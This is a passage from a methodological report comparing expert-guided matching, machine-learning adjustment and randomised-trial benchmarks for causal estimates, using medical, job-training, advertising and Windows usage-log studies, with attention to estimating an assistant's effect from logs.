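Keele and Small used completed studies instead. In 2018 they published their plan and named the five studies in advance, so that nobody could suspect them of dropping inconvenient ones. They kept each original match and treated its estimate as the benchmark. They then re-analysed the data with BART, Super Learner and generalised random forests, and compared the estimates and 95% intervals.

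The plan protects against selective reporting, but the five studies are not a random sample of matching studies. Keele co-authored three of the five, on elections, antibiotics and surgery.

| Study | Treatment | Sample | Main priorities in the original match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart catheters | A catheter to monitor critically ill patients | 5,735 patients, 2,184 treated | Eight covariates chosen by clinicians, including age and coma score |
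| Louisiana elections | At least one Black candidate for mayor | 1,006 general elections, plus runoffs | Share of Black residents, year of election |
| Antibiotics in children | A protocol that uses a blood marker to guide antibiotics | 5,044 children, 505 treated | Identical diagnoses, similar distributions of age and severity |
| Chilean earthquake | Living in an area hit by the 2010 earthquake | 10,057 people, 2,752 treated | Identical sex, age group and ethnic category; balance on health, housing and income |
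| Emergency surgery | Surgery in patients over 65 | 351,850 patients | Same hospital, type of condition and type of dementia |

Keele and Small used the software's default settings for the machine-learning methods and estimated the ATT. Their Super Learner combined a generalised linear model, random forests and the lasso (a regression that drops weak predictors). They tried trimming the data for BART, found that it made no difference, and reported the untrimmed results.

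They also gave the algorithms the same covariates that the original researchers chose. This makes the comparison fair, but the algorithms therefore benefited from expert knowledge too. In the election study, for example, they added an indicator for each year to imitate the match on election dates. The comparison tests whether ranking covariates changes the answer once experts have decided which ones to include, not what happens when an algorithm receives hundreds of unselected columns from a usage log.

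The next table gives the estimates from the paper's January 2019 version, with 95% intervals in brackets. Effects on proportions are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Expert-guided match | BART | Super Learner | Generalised random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catheters: deaths within six months | 4.6 (0 to 9) | 4.6 (2.0 to 7.2) | 4.7 (2.5 to 6.8) | 3.9 (1.4 to 6.4) |
| Catheters: days in hospital | 1.25 (−1.16 to 3.66) | 1.40 (−0.53 to 3.32) | 2.01 (0.60 to 3.41) | 2.93 (1.42 to 4.44) |
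| Catheters: cost, dollars | 9,927 (3,197 to 16,656) | 10,496 (7,495 to 13,496) | 12,985 (10,025 to 15,944) | 14,986 (11,714 to 18,259) |
| Elections: Black turnout, general | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.1) | 2.7 (−0.4 to 5.8) | 2.5 (1.1 to 3.9) | 2.3 (−2.1 to 6.6) |
| Elections: Black turnout, runoffs | 5.1 (−3.5 to 14) | 4.6 (−0.5 to 9.7) | −2.2 (−7.9 to 3.5) | −0.2 (−6.8 to 6.3) |
| Elections: Black turnout, selected runoffs | 3.0 (−11 to 17) | 5.4 (−0.5 to 11.2) | −9.7 (−32.4 to 13.0) | 0.8 (−6.5 to 8.1) |
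| Antibiotics: 72-hour outcome | 11.2 (4.9 to 17) | 9 (4 to 15) | 11 (6 to 15) | 10 (5 to 15) |
| Antibiotics: treatment started | 20.2 (15 to 25) | 29 (23 to 34) | 22 (18.4 to 24.8) | 21.5 (17.8 to 25.2) |
| Earthquake: trauma score | 18.4 (17 to 19) | 28.6 (26.5 to 30.7) | 25.5 (20.5 to 30.5) | 28.3 (25.9 to 30.6) |
| Surgery: long hospital stay | 9.8 (8.8 to 11) | 8.4 (7.6 to 9.3) | 8.0 (7.3 to 8.7) | 8.2 (7.5 to 9.0) |
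| Surgery: deaths | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.15) | −1.0 (−1.4 to −0.5) | −2.3 (−3.1 to −1.6) | −1.8 (−2.6 to −0.9) |
| Surgery: days in hospital | 3.70 (3.5 to 3.9) | 3.35 (3.24 to 3.46) | 3.55 (3.37 to 3.73) | 3.64 (interval misprinted) |

The surgery rows cover only patients with dementia, for reasons explained below. The direction of the 72-hour antibiotic result is unclear because the outcome is given as treatment for less than 72 hours in the paper's text but more than 72 hours in its table.

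### Does the verdict fit the figures?

Keele and Small conclude that the two approaches "mostly produce nearly identical results", with one clear exception, the earthquake study. Their figures show less agreement than that. In four of the twelve rows, the largest estimate is within 25% of the smallest. In six others it is at least 40% larger, and in the two rows on runoff elections the estimates have different signs. The true value is not known for any row, so we can't tell which estimates are closest to it.

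The match estimate of the catheter's extra cost is $9,927 per patient, and the forest estimate is $14,986, which is 51% higher. Across the 2,184 patients who had the catheter, the difference comes to about $11 million. All four intervals overlap, but the BART and forest estimates differ by $4,490, or about 2.0 standard errors before allowing for any correlation between estimates from the same patients. Hidden bias should be much the same in both, so at least one of them probably adjusted badly for the recorded covariates.

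For days in hospital, the choice of method changes whether the result is statistically significant. The intervals from the match and BART include zero, while those from Super Learner and the forest do not, partly because the methods differ in precision. With an interval as wide as the match's, Super Learner's estimate of 2.01 days would not have been significant either, although the forest's 2.93 days still would. Looking only at significance therefore exaggerates the disagreement, but whether the catheter adds one day or three still matters to a hospital planning its beds.

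The four estimates for the general elections are close, between 2.3 and 3.4 points, but they don't all cover the same elections. To meet their strict limits on the share of Black residents, the original researchers kept only 394 of the 1,006 elections, while the machine-learning methods used all 1,006. Keele and Small acknowledge that the match no longer estimates the ATT. Running the algorithms on the 394 matched elections would have shown whether the methods give similar estimates for the same elections or whether two different effects happen to be similar.

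The runoff data covered too few elections to support a firm conclusion. The match used 54 elections and the algorithms used 187. In the subset where the original researchers thought hidden bias was least likely, the match used 30 and the algorithms 96, and the estimates ranged from −9.7 to 5.4 points. The estimates are statistically indistinguishable only because the intervals are so wide, and a campaign could not tell from them whether a Black candidate raises or lowers Black turnout.

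In the children's study, all four methods put the 72-hour effect between 9 and 11 points. For starting antibiotics, three estimates lie between 20 and 22 points, but BART's is 29. Keele and Small call BART a slight outlier and suspect that it put more weight on some general feature of the data related to the outcome. "Slight" understates the gap between BART's estimate and the matching estimate. It is about 2.3 standard errors even if the two estimates are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be noise.

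### Eighteen points or twenty-nine

The earthquake study is the only one in which the expert-guided match gave a clearly different estimate from all three algorithms. It used a questionnaire to compare symptoms of post-traumatic stress in residents of damaged areas with those in Chileans who lived far enough away to be unaffected. The match estimated an effect of 18.4 points, while the machine-learning estimates ranged from 25.5 to 28.6.

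Keele and Small suspected that the priorities had caused the gap, so they matched the same data again with a Mahalanobis distance and a propensity-score caliper but no special constraints. They got an estimate of 29.3 points, with an interval from 27 to 32. They concluded that the priorities were the cause, but said they did not know which estimate was closer to the truth.

The priorities are a plausible cause, but the new match changed other things too. The original had 2,520 pairs. The new one had a sample of 3,842, which is 1,921 pairs if that figure counts people, so it probably left out several hundred affected residents whom the original had included. The original's interval is 2 points wide and the new one's is 5, but the original's extra pairs would narrow a 5-point interval only to about 4.4. The two analyses may therefore also differ in how they calculated the effect or its uncertainty.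 A cleaner test would have kept the same residents and calculations and removed one priority at a time.

That would also have shown the experts which constraint mattered. Nobody can tell now, because all the constraints were removed at once. If relaxing the balance on housing quality alone had moved the estimate by 10 points, for example, the experts could have asked whether housing affects trauma or merely reflects where people live.

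### The surgery study and its misprint

Because BART had run out of memory on the emergency surgery data, Keele and Small limited the comparison to patients with dementia and removed the hospital indicators. They matched these patients again without requiring pairs from the same hospital, and compared the algorithms with this new match. This removed one of the experts' main priorities, so the study cannot show whether matching within hospitals gives a different answer from machine learning.

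The estimated effects on hospital stays are fairly similar across methods. For deaths, surgery prevents an estimated 7 per 1,000 patients using the match and 23 using Super Learner, and the two intervals do not overlap. Keele and Small report this and judge that the differences are not large. The absolute difference in deaths is 1.6 percentage points, which a surgeon deciding whether to operate on a frail patient could reasonably consider large. In each of the three surgery rows, at least one machine-learning interval lies wholly outside the match's, although the gap for days in hospital could be due to rounding.

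The forest's interval for days in hospital must be an error, because the table gives an estimate of 3.64 days and an interval from −0.19 to 0.16, which does not contain it. If these numbers are distances from the estimate, the interval would be 3.45 to 3.80, about as wide as Super Learner's, but this is a guess. That cell should not be used to judge the forest's precision.

Keele and Small may have softened their verdict. In the abstract of the January 2019 version, they wrote that they "find little difference across the methods". The abstract of the final paper, published in *The American Statistician* in 2021, omits that statement.

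### Which algorithm, as well as which approach

The re-analyses support a narrower version of the verdict, that the expert-prioritised match usually gives an estimate similar to at least one algorithm's. On catheter costs, the match and BART differ by $569, while BART and the forest differ by $4,490. In the runoffs, the match and BART again give similar estimates, while Super Learner's has the opposite sign. On surgical deaths, the match is closer to BART than BART is to either of the other algorithms. Except in the earthquake study, the choice of machine-learning method often affects the estimate more than the choice between expert-prioritised matching and machine learning.

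Keele and Small treat hidden bias as fixed, so they also take similar estimates as a sign that misspecification bias is small, or at least small enough for matching to remove, and that the contest's data were unusually difficult. This inference is reasonable for deaths after catheterisation, where four different methods give estimates between 3.9 and 4.7 points. It is weak for the runoffs, where noise could conceal a large bias, and the results for catheterisation costs are evidence against it.

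The five studies also left less room for misspecification than many usage logs would. The election researchers matched on nine characteristics of each town and election, and the earthquake researchers matched on 46 characteristics of each resident. People who understood the question had chosen all of these characteristics. A log of daily activity has sudden changes, trends and hundreds of overlapping measures, so two methods can differ in many more ways.

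### What Keele and Small advise

They first advise analysts to use whichever flexible method they know best. They compare the analyst to a doctor with two equally good procedures, who will probably perform the familiar one more skilfully. This is sensible if the methods are equally good for the data in question. But default settings require little skill, and the four estimates of catheter costs came from competent analysts working with the same patients.

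They also suggest running the expert-guided match first and the algorithms second. If the results differ, the analyst looks for which expert priority caused the difference, and may find that conventional wisdom in the field is wrong. The earthquake study shows the value of comparing methods, since nobody would have questioned the figure of 18.4 points without a second method.

If the results agree, Keele and Small see little need to do more. Their own figures show how much this rule depends on the choice of algorithm. For catheter costs, an analyst who compared the match with BART would find agreement to within 6% and report about $10,000, while one who compared it with the forest would find a gap of 51% and start looking for the cause. Running all three algorithms, as Keele and Small did, gives better protection than applying the two-step rule with only one.

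The rule also seems to conflict with the end of the same discussion, where Keele and Small argue that the form of adjustment will rarely make an observational study convincing and that design generally matters more. They expect a skilful placebo test to do far more to settle a question than either matching or machine learning, and they recommend looking for natural experiments, in which chance or an outside event decides who receives the treatment. The advice is consistent only if "little else" means little other statistical adjustment. An employer who took the rule to mean that adjustment is enough would skip the checks that Keele and Small consider most persuasive.

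## Tests against randomised trials of surgery and job training

The estimates in the five re-analysed studies could not be checked because the true effects were unknown. A randomised trial provides a benchmark. Researchers estimate an effect from the trial and again from people who chose their own treatment, then see how close adjustment brings the second estimate to the first. They have done this with surgery for acid reflux, a job-training programme and short lessons for students.

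### What must be the same in both samples

The cheapest test keeps a trial's treated group and replaces its control group with people from elsewhere, such as respondents to a national survey. If nothing else differs, the gap between the new estimate and the trial's measures the error left after adjustment. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers*, point out that other things usually differ. The outside group may live in other places, answer a different version of the questionnaire or take part at another time. These differences may explain a disagreement between the two estimates, or they may cancel out the error left after adjustment and make the estimates agree.

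In a stronger test, the trial and the observational study cover the same places and period, and use the same entry rules, treatments, outcome measures and length of follow-up. Both must also estimate the same effect for the same population. An analyst who trims the observational sample must therefore remove the same kinds of people from the trial, and should not compare the effect of being offered a treatment in one study with the effect of taking it in the other.

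Researchers often express the error in standard deviations:

standardised bias = (trial estimate − observational estimate) / standard deviation in the trial's control group

If a trial found that an assistant added 3 tasks a week, the estimate from the log was 4, and the standard deviation was 5, the standardised bias would be −0.2. The trial's estimate is uncertain, so part of any gap may be noise.

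### Surgery for acid reflux

The REFLUX study compared keyhole surgery with long-term medication at 21 British hospitals between 2001 and 2004. Of its 810 patients, 357 agreed to have their treatment assigned at random. The other 453 declined and chose their own treatment, with 261 choosing surgery and 192 medication. The same entry rules applied to both groups. Patients had to be taking the medication already, and their doctors had to be unsure which treatment would be better.

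The patients who chose surgery were in worse health than those who chose medicine, and the two groups' heartburn scores differed by 1.08 standard deviations. In the trial, no listed characteristic differed by more than 0.18 standard deviations. Keele and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, body mass index, employment, education, initial health, symptoms and hospital in 20 different ways. They compared each result with the trial's for two outcomes, general health status after three months and quality of life with reflux. The table shows some of the results, including several from the statistics packages R and Stata.

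| Method | Significantly different from the trial on health status? | On quality of life? |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity-score matching, in R and in Stata | Yes | Yes |
| Nearest-neighbour matching, in Stata | Yes | Yes |
| Mahalanobis matching with a propensity-score caliper | No | Yes |
| Cardinality matching | No | No |
| Generalised random forest | No | No |
| BART | No | No |
| Super Learner with targeted maximum likelihood | No | Yes |

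Simple propensity-score matching did worst, because it left large differences between the groups. Cardinality matching, which sets limits on those differences in advance, came close to the trial's results on both outcomes without further adjustment. Machine learning had mixed results. Super Learner's estimate of the quality-of-life effect differed from the trial's by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and adding more learners did not help.

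Across all 20 methods, the summary table marks 4 estimates as significantly biased on health status and 8 on quality of life. It marks Stata's inverse-probability weighting as biased on health status but not on quality of life, while the text describes the reverse, so the two results may have been swapped.

The results also depended on the software. Regression adjustment was significantly biased on quality of life in Stata but not in R. Adding a regression after propensity-score matching in R removed most of the error on both outcomes, but adding one after nearest-neighbour matching in Stata reduced the error only on health status.

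These samples are small for telling methods apart. In a simple comparison of averages between groups this size, a bias would have to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Adjusting for initial health can lower that threshold, but an estimate can still pass the test with an error large enough to matter. For example, BART's estimate for quality of life passed although it was off by nearly 0.15 standard deviations.

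Keele and colleagues also ranked the methods by what they call mean-squared error. Their measure adds the length of the 95% confidence interval to the squared bias, whereas the usual definition adds the variance of the estimate. As a result, the weight given to bias depends on the units of the outcome. Suppose an estimate of health status, on a scale where patients average about 0.7, is wrong by 0.05 and has an interval 0.10 wide. The squared bias is 0.0025, so the interval accounts for nearly all of the total. On a scale of around 100 points, an error of 8 and an interval 8 wide give 64 + 8, so the bias accounts for most of it. This may explain why propensity-score matching in R ties with Super Learner on health status, at 0.11, although only the matching estimate was significantly biased.

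Another difficulty is that many patients did not receive the treatment they were assigned or first chose. In the trial, 67 of the 178 patients assigned to surgery received medicine instead, and 10 of the 179 assigned to medicine had surgery. Of the 261 patients who chose surgery, 43 switched away from it, and 6 of the 192 who chose medicine switched to surgery. Keele and colleagues grouped everyone by original assignment or choice, a rule called intention to treat.

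The effects in the two samples can differ even when the same rule is applied to both. Assignment to surgery raised a patient's chance of having the operation by 57 percentage points, while choosing surgery raised it by 80. If the operation helped everyone equally, a perfect adjustment would give an effect about 40% larger than the trial's, so an estimate that matched the trial's would be too low. On health status, only one of the estimates computed in R was above the trial's, so the others may have been further from the truth than a comparison with the trial suggests.

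The success of cardinality matching in REFLUX is encouraging, but the study did not test expert-prioritised matching, because it did not compare an analysis that used clinicians' ranking of the covariates with one that did not. Keele and colleagues recommend the same two-step plan as Keele and Small, but they did not try it on these patients.

Keele and colleagues are firmer in advising analysts to use several methods. In the abstract of the version published in 2021, they explain that this represents the uncertainty that comes from the choice of method. An analyst who follows this advice reports the whole range of estimates.

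### Four decades of job-training data

The best-known test of this kind uses National Supported Work, a 1970s programme that gave Americans with very poor employment prospects, such as former offenders and women on welfare, up to 12 months of training and then help in finding a job. Its evaluators randomly assigned about half of the roughly 6,600 people in the study to a control group. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced this control group with respondents to two national surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID).

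The survey respondents differed greatly from the men in the trial, who had earned about $3,000 in 1975, against $14,000 in the CPS group and $19,000 in the PSID group. By the trial's estimate, training raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde's regressions on the survey data gave widely varying estimates of the effect, many of them large losses.

According to Imbens and Xu, Dehejia and Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1999, using a subset of 185 trained men with earnings records for both 1974 and 1975. The trial's effect for this subset was $1,794, and propensity-score methods gave estimates close to that. Most later work uses the same men, including a re-analysis this year by Young and Dillon.

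| Comparison group | Analysis | Trial estimate | Estimates using survey respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Imbens and Xu, trimmed | $1,911 | Centred on the trial estimate |
| CPS | Young and Dillon, trimmed | $1,761 | About $1,100 to $2,400 |
| PSID | Imbens and Xu, untrimmed | $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID | Imbens and Xu, trimmed | $306 | All negative |
| PSID | Young and Dillon, trimmed | $1,775 | About −$1,300 from matching, about $1,000 from three others |

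Adjustment did well with the CPS group, given that the trained men earned $8,497 less than the survey respondents before any adjustment. Young and Dillon's four methods all gave estimates within the trial's confidence interval, but that interval is wide. The estimates cover a range of $1,300, nearly three-quarters of the effect itself, so a programme costing $1,500 per person would look worthwhile on the highest estimate but not on the lowest.

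The PSID results show that estimates can agree with each other and still mislead. Trimming brought Imbens and Xu's estimates closer together, and all of them were negative, while the trial showed a small gain that was not statistically significant. The estimates were too imprecise to differ significantly from the trial's. Even so, an analyst without the trial would have had negative estimates from all nine adjustment methods and could have concluded that training lowered earnings.

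The cut-offs for trimming also made a large difference. Imbens and Xu kept men with propensity scores between 0.2 and 0.8 and then matched each trained man to one survey respondent. Young and Dillon retained more of the sample by keeping scores between 0.109 and 0.891. Their trial estimate was $1,775, compared with Imbens and Xu's $306, and three of their four methods gave a gain instead of a loss.

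A method can also estimate the average effect accurately because its errors for different people cancel out. With the untrimmed CPS group, a doubly robust method came close to the trial's average effect. Imbens and Xu then used a causal forest to estimate the effect for each kind of trained man. These effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data. With the CPS group they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative. An employer who used estimates like these to decide which workers should get an assistant could choose the wrong workers even if the average was right.

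A placebo test would have raised doubts about the main estimates. Training could not have changed what the men earned in 1975, before it began, so Imbens and Xu estimated its "effect" on those earnings. Every method applied to the survey data showed a large loss in earnings with either comparison group, and trimming did not remove it. The trainees may have differed from the comparison groups in unrecorded ways, such as perseverance. Alternatively, 1975 earnings may be an important confounder, which this test has to leave out of the adjustment. The failure therefore removes a reason to trust the main estimates, but does not prove that they are biased.

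In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks earnings for 1974, modern methods also gave fairly similar estimates once there was enough overlap. Most of these estimates were negative, whereas the trial estimate was $886. The missing year of earnings may partly explain this, but we cannot tell from comparing the two samples, because Dehejia and Wahba's subset includes only 62% of the original trained group. Imbens and Xu conclude that pairing this subset with the CPS group is unusually favourable.

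The same caution applies to the Netflix agent, which Chou and colleagues tested on these data. The figure of $1,794 might have been in the language model's training data, so they disguised the data by resampling the men, renaming the columns and shifting the trained men's earnings. When they pasted the disguised data into the model's prompt, its estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of the shift, so it was not simply repeating the published figure.

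Over 20 resampled versions, the complete workflow had a median error of 19% with the CPS group and 52% with the PSID group, or about $340 and $930 on an effect of $1,794. When the model wrote its own code, its errors were not reliably smaller than the effect itself, even when it was instructed to use double machine learning. The agent's critic withheld approval of the PSID estimate in 19 of the 20 versions because overlap was poor. This warning was useful, since a 52% error could make a good investment look like a bad one. But all 20 versions draw on the same few hundred men and the same surveys, so they are not independent tests.

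### Better covariates or a better method

REFLUX and most of the job-training analyses vary the method but keep the same covariates. Shadish and colleagues varied both. They also randomised who entered the trial, which REFLUX had left to the patients. They used month of birth to assign 445 psychology students either to a randomised trial of two lessons or to a free choice between them. The lessons, one in mathematics and one in vocabulary, each lasted about 15 minutes. Students from both groups attended the same sessions and took the same tests afterwards. Of the 210 who could choose, 131 picked vocabulary.

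Beforehand, the researchers had measured 25 characteristics that might explain the choice, including test scores, grades, personality, anxiety about mathematics and whether students liked the subject. They adjusted for these with ordinary regression and several propensity-score methods. One of these methods, stratification, sorts people into five bands by propensity score and compares them within each band. The researchers then repeated the stratification with only sex, age, marital status and ethnicity, which they call "predictors of convenience".

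| Estimate | Effect of mathematics lesson, points | Effect of vocabulary lesson, points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Free choice, unadjusted | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Regression, full covariates | 3.85 | 8.21 |
| Propensity-score weighting, full covariates | 3.67 | 8.22 |
| Stratification, full covariates | 3.72 | 8.15 |
| Stratification, convenience covariates | 4.84 | 8.77 |

The choice of covariates affected the estimates more than the choice of method. With the full set of covariates, nine versions of the adjustment gave effects between 3.60 and 4.05 points for mathematics, a range of 0.45. Stratifying on the convenience covariates instead moved the estimate by 1.12 points, almost back to the unadjusted figure. For vocabulary, changing the method moved the estimate by at most 0.29 points, compared with 0.62 for changing the covariates.

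The usual balance checks would not have revealed the problem to a researcher who had recorded only the convenience covariates, because stratifying on those covariates balanced them well. But when Shadish and colleagues compared the spread of all 25 characteristics in the two groups, 9 were outside the recommended limits after this stratification, compared with 8 before any adjustment and 3 after adjustment with the full set.

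Expert knowledge helped Shadish and colleagues decide what to record. They based one of their questionnaires on an interview with a student adviser. Some of the most informative answers were about preferences. Liking mathematics had a correlation of −0.36 with choosing vocabulary and 0.47 with the mathematics score, whereas age had almost no correlation with the choice. A usage log is more likely to contain a worker's job grade than how much she enjoys writing.

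The size of the original bias is uncertain, because the unadjusted estimates differed from the trial's by only 1.5 standard errors for mathematics and 1.2 for vocabulary. In a published comment, Little, Long and Lin accept that adjusting for good covariates can reduce bias, but find the evidence too limited to rank regression against propensity scores. The study did not try flexible machine learning or expert-prioritised matching. It also had almost no dropouts, and a brief lesson is unlike a tool that people take up over months for their own reasons.

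Researchers often have many covariates but little idea why people chose a treatment, and analysts of usage logs are usually in the same position. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Reduction In Quasi-Experiments With Little Selection Theory But Many Covariates*, found that covering many domains, or kinds of characteristic, mattered more than having many measures from a few. The most varied set removed almost all the bias when it had at least five covariates from each domain. Leaving out the most important covariates made adjustment less effective, even when many others were available.

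If this holds for software, 200 columns of clicks, logins and active hours may reduce bias less than one would expect from so many variables, because they all measure activity. Asking people five questions about their workload and five about their attitudes to the assistant, before anyone adopts it, could improve the estimate more than replacing a regression with a causal forest.

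## Tests against randomised trials on product logs

If the variety of covariates matters more than their number, a log with thousands of columns about online activity could still be a poor basis for adjustment. Facebook and Microsoft provide good tests of this, because both have run large randomised trials on products whose use they also log. These trials are the closest benchmarks for an assistant's logs because the covariates come from routine records and people came across the ad or feature during ordinary use of a product.

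### Five thousand columns at Facebook

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments that started on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. In each, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, which could see the ad, and a control group, which could not. The median experiment ran for 30 days and covered about 7.3 million people. In the median test group, 77% of people saw the ad. The rest did not visit Facebook at the right moments, or other advertisers won the ad space.

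The benchmark is the effect on people who saw the ad (the ATT). To estimate it from a trial, the researchers compared the whole test group with the whole control group and divided the difference by the share of the test group that saw the ad. For example, if purchases were 0.077 percentage points more common in the test group and 77% of that group saw the ad, the effect on those who saw it was 0.1 percentage points. For the observational estimate, they used only the test group and compared people who saw the ad with people who did not, as an advertiser without a trial would have to do.

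They adjusted for more than 5,000 covariates of four kinds:

- personal characteristics and past activity, such as age, number of friends and clicks on earlier ads;
- thousands of interests, such as cooking or types of film;
- Facebook's own prediction of how likely the person was to respond to the ad;
- whether the person had already taken the action in question, such as buying from the advertiser, in the previous month.

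The researchers compared two methods of adjustment, double machine learning and stratification by propensity score into 100 bands, which they call stratified propensity-score matching. Both methods used predictions from neural networks. Most experiments tracked several outcomes, which gave 1,673 comparisons in total. The table shows median lifts. A lift is the percentage increase over what the people who saw the ad would have done without it.

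| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Stratified propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Errors of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose 10,500 of the people who saw an ad bought the product, and 10,000 of them would have bought it anyway, a lift of 5%. An advertiser who estimates the lift at 24% will think that only about 8,500 would have bought anyway, and will credit the ad with 2,000 sales instead of 500. If each sale earns $10 before advertising costs and the campaign cost $10,000, the advertiser lost $5,000 but will think the campaign made $10,000.

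Double machine learning's typical error on a single outcome was larger than the gap between the medians. Its median error was 57 percentage points of lift for late steps and more than 100 points for early and middle steps. Its estimates differed significantly from the trial's in 75% of the comparisons, while estimates from stratified matching did so in 89%. Double machine learning came closer to the trial than the raw comparison did about four times in five, but it removed at least 80% of the raw comparison's error in only 20% of cases for early steps, 42% for middle steps and 31% for late steps.

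### The missing auction records

Before a person sees an ad on Facebook, the ad must enter an auction for a space on that person's page, win it, and appear in a part of the page the person reaches. Whether it wins depends on the rival bids at that moment and on Facebook's prediction of how the person will respond, which is updated throughout the campaign. Facebook did not keep these details for later analysis. The researchers had people's characteristics and interests as of the Sunday before the campaign, and the prediction from the first auction that considered each person. Someone who starts looking for running shoes a week later becomes more likely to see a shoe ad and to buy shoes, but the covariates do not capture this change.

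Gordon and colleagues therefore consider the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". This is plausible, but they had no auction records to test it with. The difference between their two methods suggests that the models also contributed to the failure. Both methods used the same covariates, so hidden bias should have been much the same in both, yet their median lifts for late steps were 24% and 64%. Poor adjustment for recorded differences probably explains much of that gap. They also tuned their neural networks on a random subset of the models and used the resulting settings for every campaign, which may have suited some campaigns badly.

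An analyst who got lifts of 24% and 64% for the same campaign would know that something was wrong, but would have no reason to suspect that both estimates were far above the true lift of 5%.

Both methods did better in campaigns aimed at new customers than in those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when a smaller share of the test group had seen the ad, which left more people for comparison. Their average errors were still high in these cases.

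No expert ranked the variables for matching in this study, so the results test the simpler kind of matching. A marketer might have ranked earlier purchases from the same advertiser first and required close agreement on them. However, an expert would still have lacked the auction records.

Using more logged features does not seem to have helped much. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used 15 hand-picked trials. In slides about the work, Zettelmeyer (2024) describes the move to 1,673 trials, and from 30 logged features to about 5,000, as "Equally depressing". Because the trials also changed, this is only a rough indication of what the extra features contributed.

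### One column chosen in advance

Another Facebook study had much better results. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied how much more likely people are to share a web link if they see that a friend has shared it. In a randomised experiment, Facebook had hidden some of these posts from some users. People who saw a friend's post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook hid the post, so seeing it made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

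Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million cases in which a user had not come across such a post. They adjusted by propensity score, using different sets of covariates. Before looking at the results, they expected the most important covariate to be the number of links to the same website that the user had shared in the previous six months.

| Covariates in the adjustment | Estimated ratio | Overestimate |
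|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| General profile and activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| The same, plus links shared to each of 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| General profile and activity, plus links shared to the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| All of these | 7.4 | 10% |

Adjusting for one well-chosen column brought the estimate closer to the trial's than adjusting for 3,703 others. Adding those others to the key column improved the estimate further, and the final result was statistically indistinguishable from the trial's. This supports using experts to decide what to record and algorithms to make use of the rest. It does not test whether experts should also rank the columns, because the weaker adjustment lacked the key column, which an algorithm with access to every column would have had.

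Part of the contrast with the advertising study comes from the size of the effects, because an adjustment that is good enough for a large effect can be useless for a small one. In their best analysis, Eckles and Bakshy underestimated by 9% how often people would have shared the link without seeing a friend's post. That error matters little when seeing the post makes people 6.8 times as likely to share. But if an advertiser underestimated sales without the ad by 9%, a true lift of 5% would look like a lift of 15%.

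Eckles and Bakshy warn that their results are less encouraging for rare or new behaviour, because nobody has a history of it. A firm that has just introduced an assistant has records of its workers' past output but not of their past use of assistants.

### One Windows feature, released in two ways

The Windows study is even closer to the case of an assistant, because users chose whether to turn on a new feature. By late 2022, the feature had been available in the settings for some months, but few people had turned it on. For the first two weeks of December, Microsoft switched it on for a random 2.6% of an experimental sample of 435,170 devices whose users had not turned it on themselves. The rest of the sample could not have the feature during the trial. Young and Dillon compared this trial with a second sample of 445,286 devices, of which 20,189 (4.5%) had the feature because their users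 had turned it on.

Microsoft has published the data but has not disclosed the nature of the feature or the outcomes. One outcome is a general measure of device performance, and the other is a yes-or-no measure that the feature was meant to change. The covariates cover how long people used the device and each browser, how engaged they had been, what kind of user they were, their region, and the device's manufacturer and hardware. They do not include past values of either outcome.

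Young and Dillon used five methods: linear regression, separate outcome models for devices with and without the feature, inverse-probability weighting, propensity-score matching, and a doubly robust combination of outcome and propensity models. The results were good for the general outcome. The table gives the estimated ATE in the outcome's units.

| Estimate for the general outcome | All devices | After trimming |
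|---|---|---|
| Trial, with doubly robust adjustment | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Users' own choice, raw difference | 1.208 | 0.552 |
| Users' own choice, doubly robust | 0.247 | 0.206 |

After trimming, the 95% intervals of all five methods contained the benchmark. The doubly robust estimate came within 0.004 of it, though this is partly luck. Given the standard errors of the estimate and the benchmark, a 90% interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.16 to 0.15, so the error could still be three-quarters as large as the effect. Even so, adjustment removed nearly all of the raw error, which at 0.34 was too large to be noise.

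### What trimming, tuning and averaging contributed

Young and Dillon's trimming removed 32% of the devices, mostly those whose users were very unlikely to turn the feature on. Before any other adjustment, this cut the error of the raw difference by about two-thirds, from 1.00 to 0.34. Without trimming, all five methods overestimated the effect somewhat, and only the doubly robust interval contained the benchmark. The removed devices would have been hard to study in any case. For those devices alone, the doubly robust estimate was 0.41, compared with 0.17 in the trial, although both figures are imprecise.

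Tuning mattered because it affected how well the models predicted. Young and Dillon repeated the doubly robust analysis with nine kinds of model. Tuned boosted trees explained about 13% of the variation in the general outcome, and a linear regression about 10%. A random forest with default settings explained 6%, and a neural network with little tuning explained 3% to 4%. Models that predicted better generally gave estimates closer to the benchmark, and the estimates from the worst-fitting models were no closer than the raw difference between the groups.

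The default random forest did far worse, estimating the effect at −55, with a standard error of 84, when the benchmark was 0.21. Its propensity scores were so unstable that a few devices received enormous weights, even after trimming. Boosted trees did nearly as well at their default settings as when tuned, which Young and Dillon attribute to luck. An analyst can compare the models' predictive accuracy without a trial.

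Averaging 50 tuned versions of each model made the smallest difference. Without averaging, the estimates varied noticeably depending on how the data were randomly split, but this variation was much smaller than the standard error and smaller than the differences between good and bad models. Averaging is worth the computing time when a decision depends on a precise figure, but it cannot correct for a model that fits badly.

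### A trial that needed adjusting

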